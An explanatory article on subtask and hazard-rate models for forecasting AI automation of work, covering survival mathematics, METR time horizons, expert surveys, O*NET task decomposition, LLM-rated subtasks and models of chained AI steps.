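# Subtask and hazard-rate models for forecasting when AI will automate work

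## What is a hazard rate, and what does it have to do with AI timelines?

Subtask and hazard-rate models forecast when artificial intelligence will be able to do a job, or all jobs, as well as people can. The forecaster divides the work into subtasks small enough to judge one at a time and gives a hazard rate to each subtask that AI cannot yet do. The hazard rate is the chance, per year or per unit of AI progress, that AI becomes able to do that subtask. The forecaster then uses these rates to calculate the date of human-level performance, when AI can do every subtask. The mathematics is much older than its use in AI forecasting. Insurers, demographers and engineers use it to study deaths, marriages and machine failures.

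Suppose a researcher's job is to test new AI models, and the job has four parts: writing the code that runs a test, designing new tests, weighing arguments about what the results mean, and signing the final report. AI already writes such code well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives evidence on the next two parts. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its employees found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. So AI can do one part of the job but not at least two others, and it can't do the whole job until it can do every part. Nobody can tell from today's results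 when that will happen, but a forecaster can ask how likely AI is to become able to do each remaining part in the coming year, given that it can't yet.

### The hazard rate and the survival curve

A hazard rate differs from an ordinary probability because of the condition "given that it has held out until now." *Assessing Product Reliability*, an engineering handbook from the US standards agency NIST, compares the rate to a car's speedometer, which shows 45 miles an hour at one instant and may show something else at the next. Units that have already failed are no longer counted. For AI, the "survivors" are the subtasks that still need a human. Suppose a job has 200 subtasks, AI can do 120 of them at the start of a year, and it becomes able to do 8 more during the year. The hazard rate for that year is 8 out of the remaining 80, or 10%, rather than 8 out of 200.

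The survival curve, written S(t), gives the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened by time t. Rodríguez, in *Survival Models*, a set of Princeton lecture notes, derives the link between the two. If λ(t) is the hazard rate at time t, then

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(x) dx).

The integral adds up all the risk that a case has faced from the start until t, and statisticians call this sum the cumulative hazard. When the rate is the same at all times, the sum is just the rate multiplied by the time, and the formula shrinks to

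S(t) = exp(−λt).

Setting S(t) to one half gives the half-life, the time after which half of the cases are gone: the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the rate, or 0.693/λ. At a hazard rate of 10% a year the half-life is 6.9 years. A quarter of the subtasks remain after 13.9 years and an eighth after 20.8. The average wait is 1/λ, here ten years, which is longer than the half-life because a few subtasks hold out for a very long time. (Strictly, a continuous rate of 0.10 removes 9.5% of the survivors in a year. If exactly 10% of them fell each year, the half-life would be 6.6 years. No forecast of AI is good enough for the difference to matter.)

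If the hazard rate is constant, a subtask that AI has failed to automate for twenty years has the same 6.9-year half-life ahead of it as one that nobody has tried to automate before. This is true of radioactive atoms but doubtful for AI. The rate could rise over time because researchers may turn their efforts to the remaining gaps, or fall because the remaining subtasks may be the hard ones.

The general formula allows the rate to rise or fall. If it is 5% a year for five years and 20% a year after that, the cumulative hazard reaches 0.25 at year five. It needs another 0.443 to reach 0.693, which takes 2.2 more years, so half of the subtasks are automated after 7.2 years. If the rate instead starts at 10% and halves every five years, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.721. Half of the subtasks are automated within about 23 years and hardly any after that, and nearly 49% never are, because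 exp(−0.721) is 0.486. Rodríguez gives the example of marriage: a population can have a median age at marriage even though some members never marry and no average exists. Likewise, a hazard model of AI can give a sensible date for automating half the work even if it gives no date for automating all of it.

The "time" in these formulas can also be measured in research effort or computing power. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, treated artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a single event. By AGI he meant programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He counted each year since 1956, when the field began, as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. After 64 years without success, the simplest rule, due to Laplace, gives a chance of 1 in 66 for the next year and 20% by 2036. Davidson thought this far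 too high, because the rule assumes even odds of success in the first year. Starting from 1 in 300 instead, he got 4% by 2036. His central estimate rose to 8% when he counted trials in researcher-years and to 15% when he counted them in computing power, because both inputs were growing fast and many more trials would fit into the same sixteen years.

Unlike in the plain constant-rate model, the forecaster in his set-up does not know the rate. Each year without success is some evidence that the rate is low, so the estimate gradually falls even though the true rate is constant.

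Measuring a hazard per unit of AI progress is more practical than measuring it per year, because the forecaster doesn't have to re-estimate it when progress speeds up. If progress doubles in speed, the yearly hazard doubles too. Thomas Kwa took this approach in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa reasons that once AI does more than half of the research, each further unit of capability automates a constant fraction of the labour still left to humans, which is effectively a constant hazard rate.

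### Two hazards with one name

So far the event has been a subtask becoming possible for AI, and we can call its rate the automation hazard. Writers on AI also use "hazard rate" for the chance that an AI agent goes wrong as it works through a single task, which we can call the failure hazard. The philosopher Toby Ord popularized this second use with Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He found that a constant chance of failure in each minute of a task roughly fits METR's measurements of how agents do on software and research tasks of different lengths. The minutes are the time a skilled human would need for the task, not the agent's running time, which is often several times shorter.

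METR summarises each agent by its time horizon, the human working time of tasks that the agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. On Ord's model this horizon is simply the agent's half-life. In early 2025 the best agent had a horizon of 59 minutes, which makes a failure hazard of 0.693/59, or about 1.2% per human minute. (Ord has since changed his mind about the constant rate: Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, now thinks that it falls.)

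The two rates use the same formula but measure different things. An automation hazard, such as 10% a year, is measured over calendar time or AI progress and concerns AI systems that do not exist yet. A failure hazard, such as 1.2% a minute, is measured over the length of one task and describes a single agent that can be tested today. Survival also has a different meaning in each case. A subtask "survives" automation if humans still have to do it, so a high hazard brings automation sooner. An agent survives a task if it reaches the end without failing, so a high hazard makes it less likely to finish.

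Readers often mistake a time horizon for a measure of how much work AI can take over. In a note on the limits of its own measure, METR (2026) warned that a 50% horizon of a given number of hours does not mean that people can hand over all tasks shorter than that. Doubling the horizon also does not double the degree of automation.

One can try to derive automation dates from an agent's failure hazard by counting a subtask as automatable once an agent completes it with some required probability. If the failure hazard halves every seven months, which was the trend Ord worked from, agents reach that probability on longer and longer subtasks, which gives a date for each subtask length. For example, if an agent's half-life is one hour, it would take three halvings of the hazard, or 21 months, to succeed half the time on a subtask that takes a human eight hours. Reaching 99% success would take about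 nine halvings, or a little over five years.

Changing the required probability therefore moves the date by three and a half years, even with the same trend. Data from outside software show the same sensitivity. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) fits a model to thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on labour-market tasks. The model estimates that by the second quarter of 2024, frontier systems had a 60% success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half. For an 80% success rate, the estimated task length stays at or below about five minutes throughout the study period.

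The argument also relies on a weaker assumption, that a task's length determines an agent's chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for an agent built on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% chance of success at around two hours therefore mostly reflected a mixture of tasks it could do and tasks it could not. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves more generally that a curve of success against task length cannot by itself separate how the risk of failure changes within a task from how tasks differ.

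Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. To infer an automation hazard from a failure hazard, one has to argue that the tested tasks resemble the job's subtasks, and they only weakly resemble subtasks like designing a useful evaluation or weighing an argument.

### What AI can do and what AI does at work

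AI can become able to do a subtask years before any employer uses it for that work. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". They counted an individual task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year, whether or not it would choose to. The forecasts discussed here concern feasibility in this sense unless stated otherwise.

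Adoption of AI can lag far behind its capability. A machine can easily sign a test report, but the company that receives the report may want a person to answer for it. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) accounts for this in a scoring rule for occupations. The rule sets a task's automation score to zero if a failure could cause severe physical harm or systemic destruction, whatever the technology can do. If the legal or reputational risk is significant, the rule caps the score at 0.3, and the worker becomes a reviewer who carries the liability. The paper acknowledges that these cut-offs are rules of thumb. Real employers will use different ones. Firms can also adopt AI before it is reliable and pay people to catch its errors.

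Davidson's definition of AGI requires that the machine cost no more than a human, and Grace and colleagues' questions about human-level performance required that machines do the work "more cheaply" than people. A forecaster who leaves out the cost requirement will get an earlier date from the same facts.

### Other ways to get a date

The most direct alternative is to ask experts. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, did so in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists.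 If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

Answers of this kind depend heavily on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close, but Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost seventy years. It suggests that few respondents based their forecasts for occupations on the tasks within them, as a subtask model requires.

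The other alternative is to extend the trend on one benchmark. This approach rests on measurements, but its forecasts go out of date quickly. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that in January 2026 her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year was 24 hours, when the record was about five. Within weeks METR estimated a new model at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by early March Cotra thought her forecast was much too low. The measurements were also becoming less precise, as the wide interval shows, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell the best models apart. Even a perfect extrapolation would only give a date for software tasks of a certain length, and wouldn't cover work that the benchmark leaves out.

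A hazard-rate model includes the omitted work and requires the forecaster to give a number for it. Those numbers are the model's weak point. NIST cautions that the precision of an estimated rate depends on how many events the observer has seen, and hardly at all on how many units are under observation, so five failures among ten units give a more precise estimate than two among a thousand. AI has automated many coding subtasks, which provides some data for estimating their hazard rate. But as of November 2026, METR had counted no cases of AI designing a useful evaluation.

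## How do hazard rates for subtasks give a date for human-level performance?

AI reaches human-level performance on a list of subtasks when it can do all of them, so the forecaster has to estimate when AI will be able to do the last one. The simplest version of the model assumes that AI cannot yet do N of the subtasks, and that each of these has the same constant automation hazard r. It also assumes that they are independent, so knowing when AI became able to do one subtask doesn't help the forecaster predict when it will be able to do another.

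The chance that AI can do a particular subtask by time t is 1 − exp(−rt), which is one minus the survival curve. For two independent subtasks the forecaster multiplies the two chances together, and for N subtasks the result is

P(all N by time t) = (1 − exp(−rt))^N.

Suppose that there are N = 100 subtasks, each with a hazard rate r of 10% a year. On average AI can do half of the subtasks after 6.9 years, 90% after 23 years and 99% after 46 years. But the chance that it can do all hundred is only 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000, after 23 years, and 37% after 46 years. It reaches 50% after 49.8 years, which is the median date for human-level performance.

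The mean takes another short argument. While all hundred subtasks remain, any of them could be next, so their hazards add up to ten a year and the first one takes a tenth of a year on average. The second has 99 candidates and takes slightly longer. When two subtasks remain the average wait is five years, and when one remains it is ten. Adding up all the waits gives

mean wait = (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/N) / r.

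For a hundred subtasks, the sum in brackets is 5.19, so the mean is 51.9 years. The formula is a textbook result for the mean of the longest of several exponential waiting times, and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi published a more general form of it in 1953. The same sum appears in the puzzle of how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of picture cards.

With r at 10% a year, the formulas give these waits in years for lists of different lengths:

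| Subtasks left (N) | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 6.9 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 15.8 | 27.0 | 45.6 | 29.3 |
| 100 | 37.8 | 49.8 | 68.6 | 51.9 |
| 1,000 | 60.7 | 72.7 | 91.6 | 74.9 |

The expected wait grows with the logarithm of N, the number of subtasks. If the hazard rate r is 10% a year and the list is already long, ten times as many subtasks add about 23 years and twice as many add about 7. The rate matters much more because the expected wait is inversely proportional to it. Halving the rate to 5% a year doubles the wait for a hundred subtasks, from about 52 years to 104, so forecasters need to estimate the rate much more carefully than the number of subtasks. If r is a rate per unit of AI progress instead of per year, the formulas give the amount of progress needed, and the forecaster must estimate separately how fast progress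 will come.

The ranges in the table cover only random variation. They assume that the rate is known exactly and that the subtasks are independent, but nobody forecasting AI can be sure of either.

### Unequal rates, fixed orders and lower thresholds

When the rates differ, the forecaster multiplies together a separate term, 1 − exp(−rt), for each subtask, using that subtask's own r. The slowest subtasks then largely determine the date, so precise estimates for the easy ones add little. If 99 of the hundred subtasks keep their 10% hazard and the last has a hazard of 1%, the mean rises from 51.9 years to about 112, and the median from 49.8 to 75. If instead the last subtask keeps its 10% hazard and the other 99 become ten times faster, the mean drops to 11.2 years, only slightly more than the ten years the slow subtask would take on average by itself.

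We should expect hazard rates to differ widely between subtasks. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their group's first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. One possible cause is that some brain functions shape behaviour but are hard to infer from it, as Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter*. Their examples include lifelong learning, emotional intelligence and metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking). A model trained on records of what people wrote and did would get little signal about these functions. Mineault et al. add that current benchmarks mostly fail to measure them, so a forecaster may have no data for the subtasks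 that determine the date.

Differences between job families are smaller among tasks that language models can already help with. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the share of cases in which workers accepted AI output without edits ranged from 49.8% for legal work to 69.0% for installation, maintenance and repair. The study covered only tasks that a language model could address at least in part, and it left out purely physical ones, so it provides little evidence about which tasks would be slowest to automate across all work.

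A fixed order also delays the date. The basic model lets AI make progress on every subtask from the start. If AI could not begin on one subtask until it had finished the one before, the waits would simply add up, to N/r. Three subtasks in a row at 10% a year take 30 years on average, against 18.3 years side by side, and a hundred in a row would take a thousand years. Nobody thinks that all work forms a single chain, but short chains are plausible: AI may need to run experiments competently before it can learn to design good ones. If the hundred subtasks form fifty such pairs, the median date moves from 49.8 years to 62.7. (Davidson, too, has a version of his model in which AGI requires several separate achievements.)

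Many definitions of human-level performance don't require every last subtask, and they give much earlier dates. The mean wait until AI can do all but m of the N subtasks is the same sum with its m largest terms removed:

mean wait for N − m subtasks = (1/(m+1) + 1/(m+2) + ... + 1/N) / r.

Dropping one subtask out of a hundred removes the final ten-year wait and leaves 41.9 years. A threshold of 95 gives 29.0 years, and a threshold of 90 gives 22.6, less than half the wait for the full set. (The figure of 41.9 years is below the 46 years at which the average share reaches 99%, because a few unlucky cases with several subtasks left over pull the average share down.)

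The date therefore depends on the exact wording of the threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI requires AI to do 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the slowest occupation sets the date. This adds only a small delay. With twenty occupations of a hundred independent subtasks each, the last occupation reaches 90% after about 28 years in the median case, only a few years later than a typical one, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out across the many subtasks in each occupation. A definition that required 100% in every occupation would not be met until AI could do the last of the 2,000 subtasks, which takes 82 years on average.

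### One general advance or many separate ones

All of these dates depend on the subtasks being independent. At the other extreme, a single general advance would let AI do all hundred subtasks at once. If that advance has a hazard of 10% a year, the forecast for each subtask stays the same, but the mean wait for the whole set drops from 51.9 years to 10.

In an intermediate case, each subtask's 10% might consist of a 5% yearly chance of a general advance that unlocks every subtask and a 5% chance of a separate advance for that subtask alone. The mean wait is then 19.8 years. If the general advance has only a 1% chance a year and the separate ones have 9%, the mean is 43.3 years. Even a fairly unlikely general advance shortens the mean wait by more than eight years, because it has several decades in which to happen.

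Two forecasters can thus agree on the hazard rate of every subtask and still disagree by a factor of five about the date. Much of the dispute between those who expect one general system and those who expect piecemeal progress has this form. Both sides may well agree that AI will soon be able to do a given piece of legal research, but they disagree about whether the same advance will also enable it to run a negotiation or whether somebody will have to solve negotiation separately.

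The best reason to expect one general system is based on how humans learn. An issue of the Alignment Newsletter, quoted in the LessWrong post *Is there a name for the theory that there will be fast...*, holds that a few underlying abilities, such as processing culture, let humans learn so many tasks so quickly. Doing almost any task well requires near-human levels of these abilities, so AI should look poor at most tasks until its underlying abilities get close to human level, then overtake people at many tasks at about the same time. A related argument, which *Is there a sound argument for generality in AI* calls the meta-solver argument, is that building one general system and letting it solve every other problem may be easier than solving each problem separately. The same post objects that breadth may be what scales up, so that systems become good in many domains without carrying much over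 from one to another.

In the strongest case for piecemeal automation, Reed (2026, *The Goodhart Singularity*) argues that AI becomes good at what it gets to practise, and that developers lack the material for practising most kinds of work. Programming is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most other work it contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps. In Reed's example, Anthropic's Claude writes persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it. Better learning methods don't help if the relevant data don't exist. Reed also cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, in which one engineer spends a week on an environment that fixes a single observed failure in a model. If each subtask needs its own week of engineering and its own data from real customers, the subtasks have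 mostly separate hazards.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, describes the same laborious process in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, though he allows that a breakthrough could make it less piecemeal. The economist Robin Hanson reached a similar conclusion before the current methods existed, arguing in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) that innovation rarely comes in large lumps. According to notes by the research group AI Impacts, Hanson compares intelligence to organisms and industry, which improve through many small things, and says he could change his view if he saw examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

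Much of this disagreement depends on whether AI will learn on the job. A system that picked up new work as quickly as a capable new employee would not need an environment built for it beforehand, so that one advance would let AI do a large share of the listed subtasks. Reed doubts this will happen, arguing that researchers could not tell a good method of continual learning from a bad one without a wide range of real problems to test it on. That argument is a stronger reason to expect a delay than to expect that no such method will come. Mineault and his colleagues include lifelong learning in their list of neglected functions. If they are right, the ability most likely to make many other subtasks possible may itself be slow to arrive.

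### What benchmark scores show about dependence

Benchmarks give some evidence on how closely AI's abilities move together. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed scores from July 2026 for 96 versions of frontier models on twelve benchmarks. One factor, roughly a single score for general ability, accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Much of this factor tracked release date, because newer models were better at nearly everything. After Zhu adjusted for the date, the figure was 59.6%, but the estimates were uncertain enough that there may have been no real drop. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes one capability number per model and similarly finds that this number predicts most benchmark scores well. It also cites an analysis with a second component, on which models score high if they are strong at coding and weak at vision and mathematics.

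The common factor may be getting weaker, but the evidence is slight. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92% of the variation across four benchmarks among models released between March 2023 and March 2024. Among models released from September 2024 on, when developers began to train models to reason at length before answering, it explained 64%. But the second group had only four models, and when Krakauer pooled all the models, the component's share stayed above 90% throughout.

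A strong common factor shows that subtasks share a pace of progress, but it doesn't show that one advance makes AI capable of all of them at once. Two benchmarks can rise together for years and still pass the human level at different times because one is harder. In Krakauer's data, scores rose on all the major benchmarks but reached 90% at different dates. The workers' evaluations in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* also fit this pattern. Success rates improved on short and long tasks alike, and the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years, with little sign of sudden jumps across whole groups of tasks.

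A shared pace affects the forecast differently. Suppose all hundred subtasks have the same hazard, but the forecaster thinks it is equally likely to be 5% or 20% a year. The subtasks are now correlated, since quick progress on the first few makes the higher rate more probable for the rest. Compared with a known hazard of 10%, the mean wait rises from 51.9 years to 64.8, but the chance that AI can do everything within 30 years also rises, from 0.6% to 39%, because at the higher rate it probably can. A forecaster who hears that AI's abilities are "highly correlated" and shortens the forecast towards ten years has confused the two kinds of dependence.

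AI's current unevenness counts against the strong form of the newsletter's argument. METR found that AI writes most of a test's code well but designs no useful tests, which would not happen if almost every task needed near-human levels of the same few abilities. Defenders can reply that AI has not reached those levels yet and manages to write code because it had so much code to learn from. That is reasonable, but it means AI can learn a subtask through practice without the general abilities, which is most of what Reed claims. I would therefore put more weight on separate hazards than on a single shared one. I would still keep the shared hazard above zero, because even a small chance of a general advance visibly changes the date, as the 1% example shows.

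### From subtasks to jobs

A worker keeps a job as long as some necessary part of it still needs a human, so the same multiplication gives a forecast for jobs. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, a theoretical paper from October, treat a job as a bundle of core tasks, all of which AI must be able to do before the job is fully automated. If AI can do a fraction f of all tasks, and a job draws its k core tasks independently from the whole range, then

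P(job fully automated) = f^k.

If AI can do 90% of tasks (f = 90%) and each job has ten core tasks, AI can do every task in 35% of jobs, and about two thirds still need a person. For AI to do half of these jobs completely, f has to reach 93.3%. At the earlier hazard of 10% a year, that takes 27 years. This is the same as the median for N = 10 in the table, because a job with ten core tasks is a list of ten subtasks.

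Jobs differ in how many core tasks they have, so Edhan and Hellman average over them. If p_k is the share of jobs with k core tasks, the share of jobs that humans still fill is the sum of p_k(1 − f^k) over all k. For example, if half of all jobs have two core tasks and half have twenty, then at f = 90% humans still fill 19% of the two-task jobs and 88% of the twenty-task jobs, or 53% overall. If every job instead had the average of eleven core tasks, humans would fill 69%.

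The paper proves that this difference disappears near full automation. As f approaches 1, the share of jobs that humans fill approaches the average number of core tasks multiplied by (1 − f). At f = 99%, this approximation gives 11% for both economies, while the exact figures are 10.1% and 10.5%. At f = 90% it gives an impossible 110%, so it is useful only when automation is almost complete.

The assumption that tasks are independent is again doubtful. The core tasks of a job tend to resemble each other, so AI will often be able to do most of them or few of them. Suppose that AI can do 98% of the tasks in one half of the economy and 82% in the other. The overall share is still 90%, but 48% of ten-task jobs are fully automated, instead of the 35% implied by independence. In the extreme case, where AI can do either all or none of the tasks in each job, the figure is 90%. The f^k rule therefore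 gives a low estimate of full automation for a given f, provided that tasks within a job are more alike than tasks drawn at random.

The list of core tasks may also be incomplete, which would make the forecast too early rather than too late. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* points out that real tasks come in bundles that are hard to separate. Language models can write a reasonable-sounding email much faster than a person, but people still handle their own email. Arvind Narayanan, in a 2026 note on Anthropic's measurements of its own automation, expects AI to take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, and humans to keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalise. In the model, that work is another subtask with a low hazard rate. If the rate is as low as 1% a year, as in the earlier example of one slow subtask, leaving it off the list cuts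 the forecast wait by more than half.

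## How is work cut into subtasks, and what is lost in the cutting?

A list of subtasks can miss work, so it matters where the list comes from. Almost all empirical studies of this kind start from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. It describes the work of 1,016 occupations in 18,796 short task statements, such as "prepare or assist in preparing simple to complex tax returns" for tax preparers. Surveys of workers add how often they do each task and how important they think it is.

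That task includes collecting the client's documents, doing the calculations and explaining the result. A forecaster who has to mark it as automatable or not will be partly wrong either way. O\*NET also has 2,087 smaller units called Detailed Work Activities, such as examining crime scenes for evidence. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* scores these instead. But O\*NET uses the same activities for many occupations, and the paper gives each activity a single score, so its scores can't show that an activity is easy to automate in one job and hard in another.

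### Splitting tasks with a language model

Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to make a finer list that stays tied to each occupation. They gave it 19,281 tasks from an earlier version of O\*NET. For each task, they asked the model to list what a human worker does from start to finish, ignoring what AI can do, and to estimate how the worker's time divides between these subtasks. They also asked it to list physical work separately, however little time it took. This produced 99,157 subtasks, about five per task. Physical work made up about a quarter of task time, gathering and processing information 38%, and decisions and judgment 6%.

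Three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, then rated every subtask for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They estimated how much of the worker's time AI could save, whether AI could finish the subtask to a professional standard without a person, and whether people still had an advantage at it. Claude rated AI agents on the tax return as follows:

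| Subtask | Share of time | Time agents could save | Could agents finish it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather and review documents | 20% | 50% | Yes |
| Compute income, deductions and credits | 25% | 60% | Yes |
| Enter data into tax software | 20% | 70% | Yes |
| Review the return | 15% | 65% | Yes |
| Communicate with the client | 12% | 30% | No |
| Authorize the return | 8% | 35% | No |

A task's rating is the average of its subtasks' ratings, weighted by time. By this measure, agents could save 55% of the time a tax return takes and finish 80% of the work alone. Reasoning models, one stage earlier, could finish none of it alone. The task's overall score is the average of the time saved, the share of the work AI can finish alone, and the share in which people have no advantage. For agents, that last share is also 80%, so the overall score is 72 out of 100.

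Some of the ratings follow directly from the instructions. Dominski and colleagues told the raters that agents cannot replace tasks that require a licence or legal authority, and that no current AI can complete physical work. The "no" for authorizing the return is therefore largely their assumption.

The level of the scores also depends on which model does the rating. For agents, the average task score was 47 with Claude, 41 with OpenAI's model and 27 with DeepSeek's. The final scores leave out DeepSeek's ratings. All the models ranked the tasks similarly, which is enough for comparing occupations. But estimating the automated share (f), the fraction of the work that AI can do, also requires the right level.

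Dominski and colleagues compared occupations using US employment data from the first halves of 2023 and 2026. Occupations whose scores had risen more did not lose workers overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation (about 12 points) the score had risen. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the fall.

### How much each task counts

To combine tasks into an occupation, a forecaster needs to weight them, but O\*NET doesn't record how much time workers spend on each one. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks*, estimated this by multiplying how often workers do a task, taken from O\*NET's surveys, by how long it takes each time. When the researchers asked a language model for the durations, the answers added up to more hours than people work. So they asked the model only which of two tasks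 takes longer, and calculated durations that fitted these rankings, the frequencies and a seven-hour day.

For 64% of the occupations, they had to drop some of the rankings to find a solution. To check the results, they had 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations rank their own tasks by duration. The estimates agreed with each group's combined ranking about as well as a typical member of the group did. This supports the estimated order of the durations more than the estimated hours.

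Weighting tasks by working time makes a large difference for some occupations. Language models could substantially speed up 44% of massage therapists' tasks, such as keeping treatment records, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take only 16% of the therapists' working time. For actuaries the figures are 37% of tasks and 89% of time, because they spend most of their day on a few long analytical tasks. (The shares of tasks count those that O\*NET calls supplemental at half weight.) Weighting by time replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations, and nine of those that dropped out were clerical or customer service jobs.

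In a hazard-rate model, the weights affect the automated share at any given moment but not the date when AI reaches human-level performance, because AI must be able to do every subtask by that date, including those that take a worker two minutes a month.

### The average and the minimum

*Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* gives an example of a task with five activities. Four are simple text generation, which AI can fully automate, so each scores 1. The fifth is physical or could have fatal consequences, so it scores 0. The average is 0.8, which suggests that AI can nearly do the task. The minimum is 0, which reflects that a person still has to be there for the fifth activity. Real ratings for the tax return give the same result, with agents able to finish 80% of it alone by the average and none of it by the minimum.

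To score each task, the paper uses the minimum, citing the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, in which one failed component can destroy the value of a whole product. It then averages the task scores, weighted by importance, to score each occupation. Under this method, 41 of 923 occupations score 0.6 or more, and data scientists score highest, at 0.71. If the paper had also used the minimum across tasks, a single task with a score of 0 would have given the whole occupation a score of 0.

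Both rules are useful, but for different purposes. If agents really took over 80% of the work on a tax return and needed no supervision, one preparer could handle up to five times as many returns. The minimum rule misses this gain completely. The average, on the other hand, gives no warning that every return still needs a preparer. Hazard-rate models use both rules: the automated share is an average, while human-level performance requires the minimum over the whole list to reach 1. (The f^k rule for jobs takes the minimum within each job and then averages over jobs.)

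The minimum also depends on how finely the forecaster cuts the work, because each extra subtask is another chance to find something AI can't do. If AI can't yet do any of the 19,281 tasks, and each has an independent hazard of 10% a year, the mean wait until AI can do them all is 104 years. Under the same assumptions, the mean wait is 121 years for the 99,157 subtasks, which describe the same work.

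Forecasters can't simply apply a hazard rate estimated from whole tasks to their subtasks, or the reverse. If a task consists of five independent subtasks, each with a hazard of 10% a year, the median wait until all five are automated is 20.4 years, compared with 6.9 for a single subtask. The hazard for the whole task starts at zero, reaches 3.3% a year after ten years and 7.3% after twenty, and slowly approaches 10%. So a model that assumes a constant hazard for subtasks can't also assume one for the tasks they make up.

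### Chains of steps

Both rules give a subtask the same score whatever comes before and after it. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue that the steps around it matter, because people have to check what AI produces. In their model, a worker who uses AI for a single step writes the request, checks the output and tries again if it is wrong. If AI does several steps in a row, which they call a chain, the worker checks only the last output. For example, a data scientist might ask AI to find the data, analyse it and draft a report, and then read only the report.

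Let t be the time it takes to request and check the final output once, and let q₁, q₂ and so on be the chances that AI gets each step right. If the failures are independent and the worker repeats the whole chain until it succeeds, then

expected human time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × ... × qₙ).

A longer chain fails more often, but it needs no extra checks along the way. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three steps (the times are in minutes here for convenience):

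| Step | Time without AI | Time to request and check once | AI's chance of success | Expected time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Middle | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Last | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each step is considered separately, the first two are quicker by hand and only the last should go to AI, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If AI does all three in a chain, the expected time is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 minutes. Giving AI the middle step saves almost 20 minutes, even though that step takes a person only 6, because when a person does the middle step, someone has to check the first step separately, which takes as long as doing the first step by hand.

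In this example, a firm that wanted to save time would already have given the middle step to AI, even though AI succeeds at it only 30% of the time. A forecaster who counts a step as automatable only once AI succeeds half the time would still count it as work that needs people.

The saving depends heavily on how easy the final check is. The model assumes that checking a chain's final output takes no longer than checking the last step alone, and that the worker always notices a mistake. If the check took more than about nine minutes instead of four, the three-step chain would be slower than the original arrangement. A reader can often see that a report is badly written, but an error in the underlying data may take much longer to find.

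The order of the steps matters too. In another example, a workflow has two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm does best to use no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two that AI does better are next to each other, AI can do both with one check, and the total falls to about 24 minutes. Changing only the order raises the share of steps done by AI from none to half.

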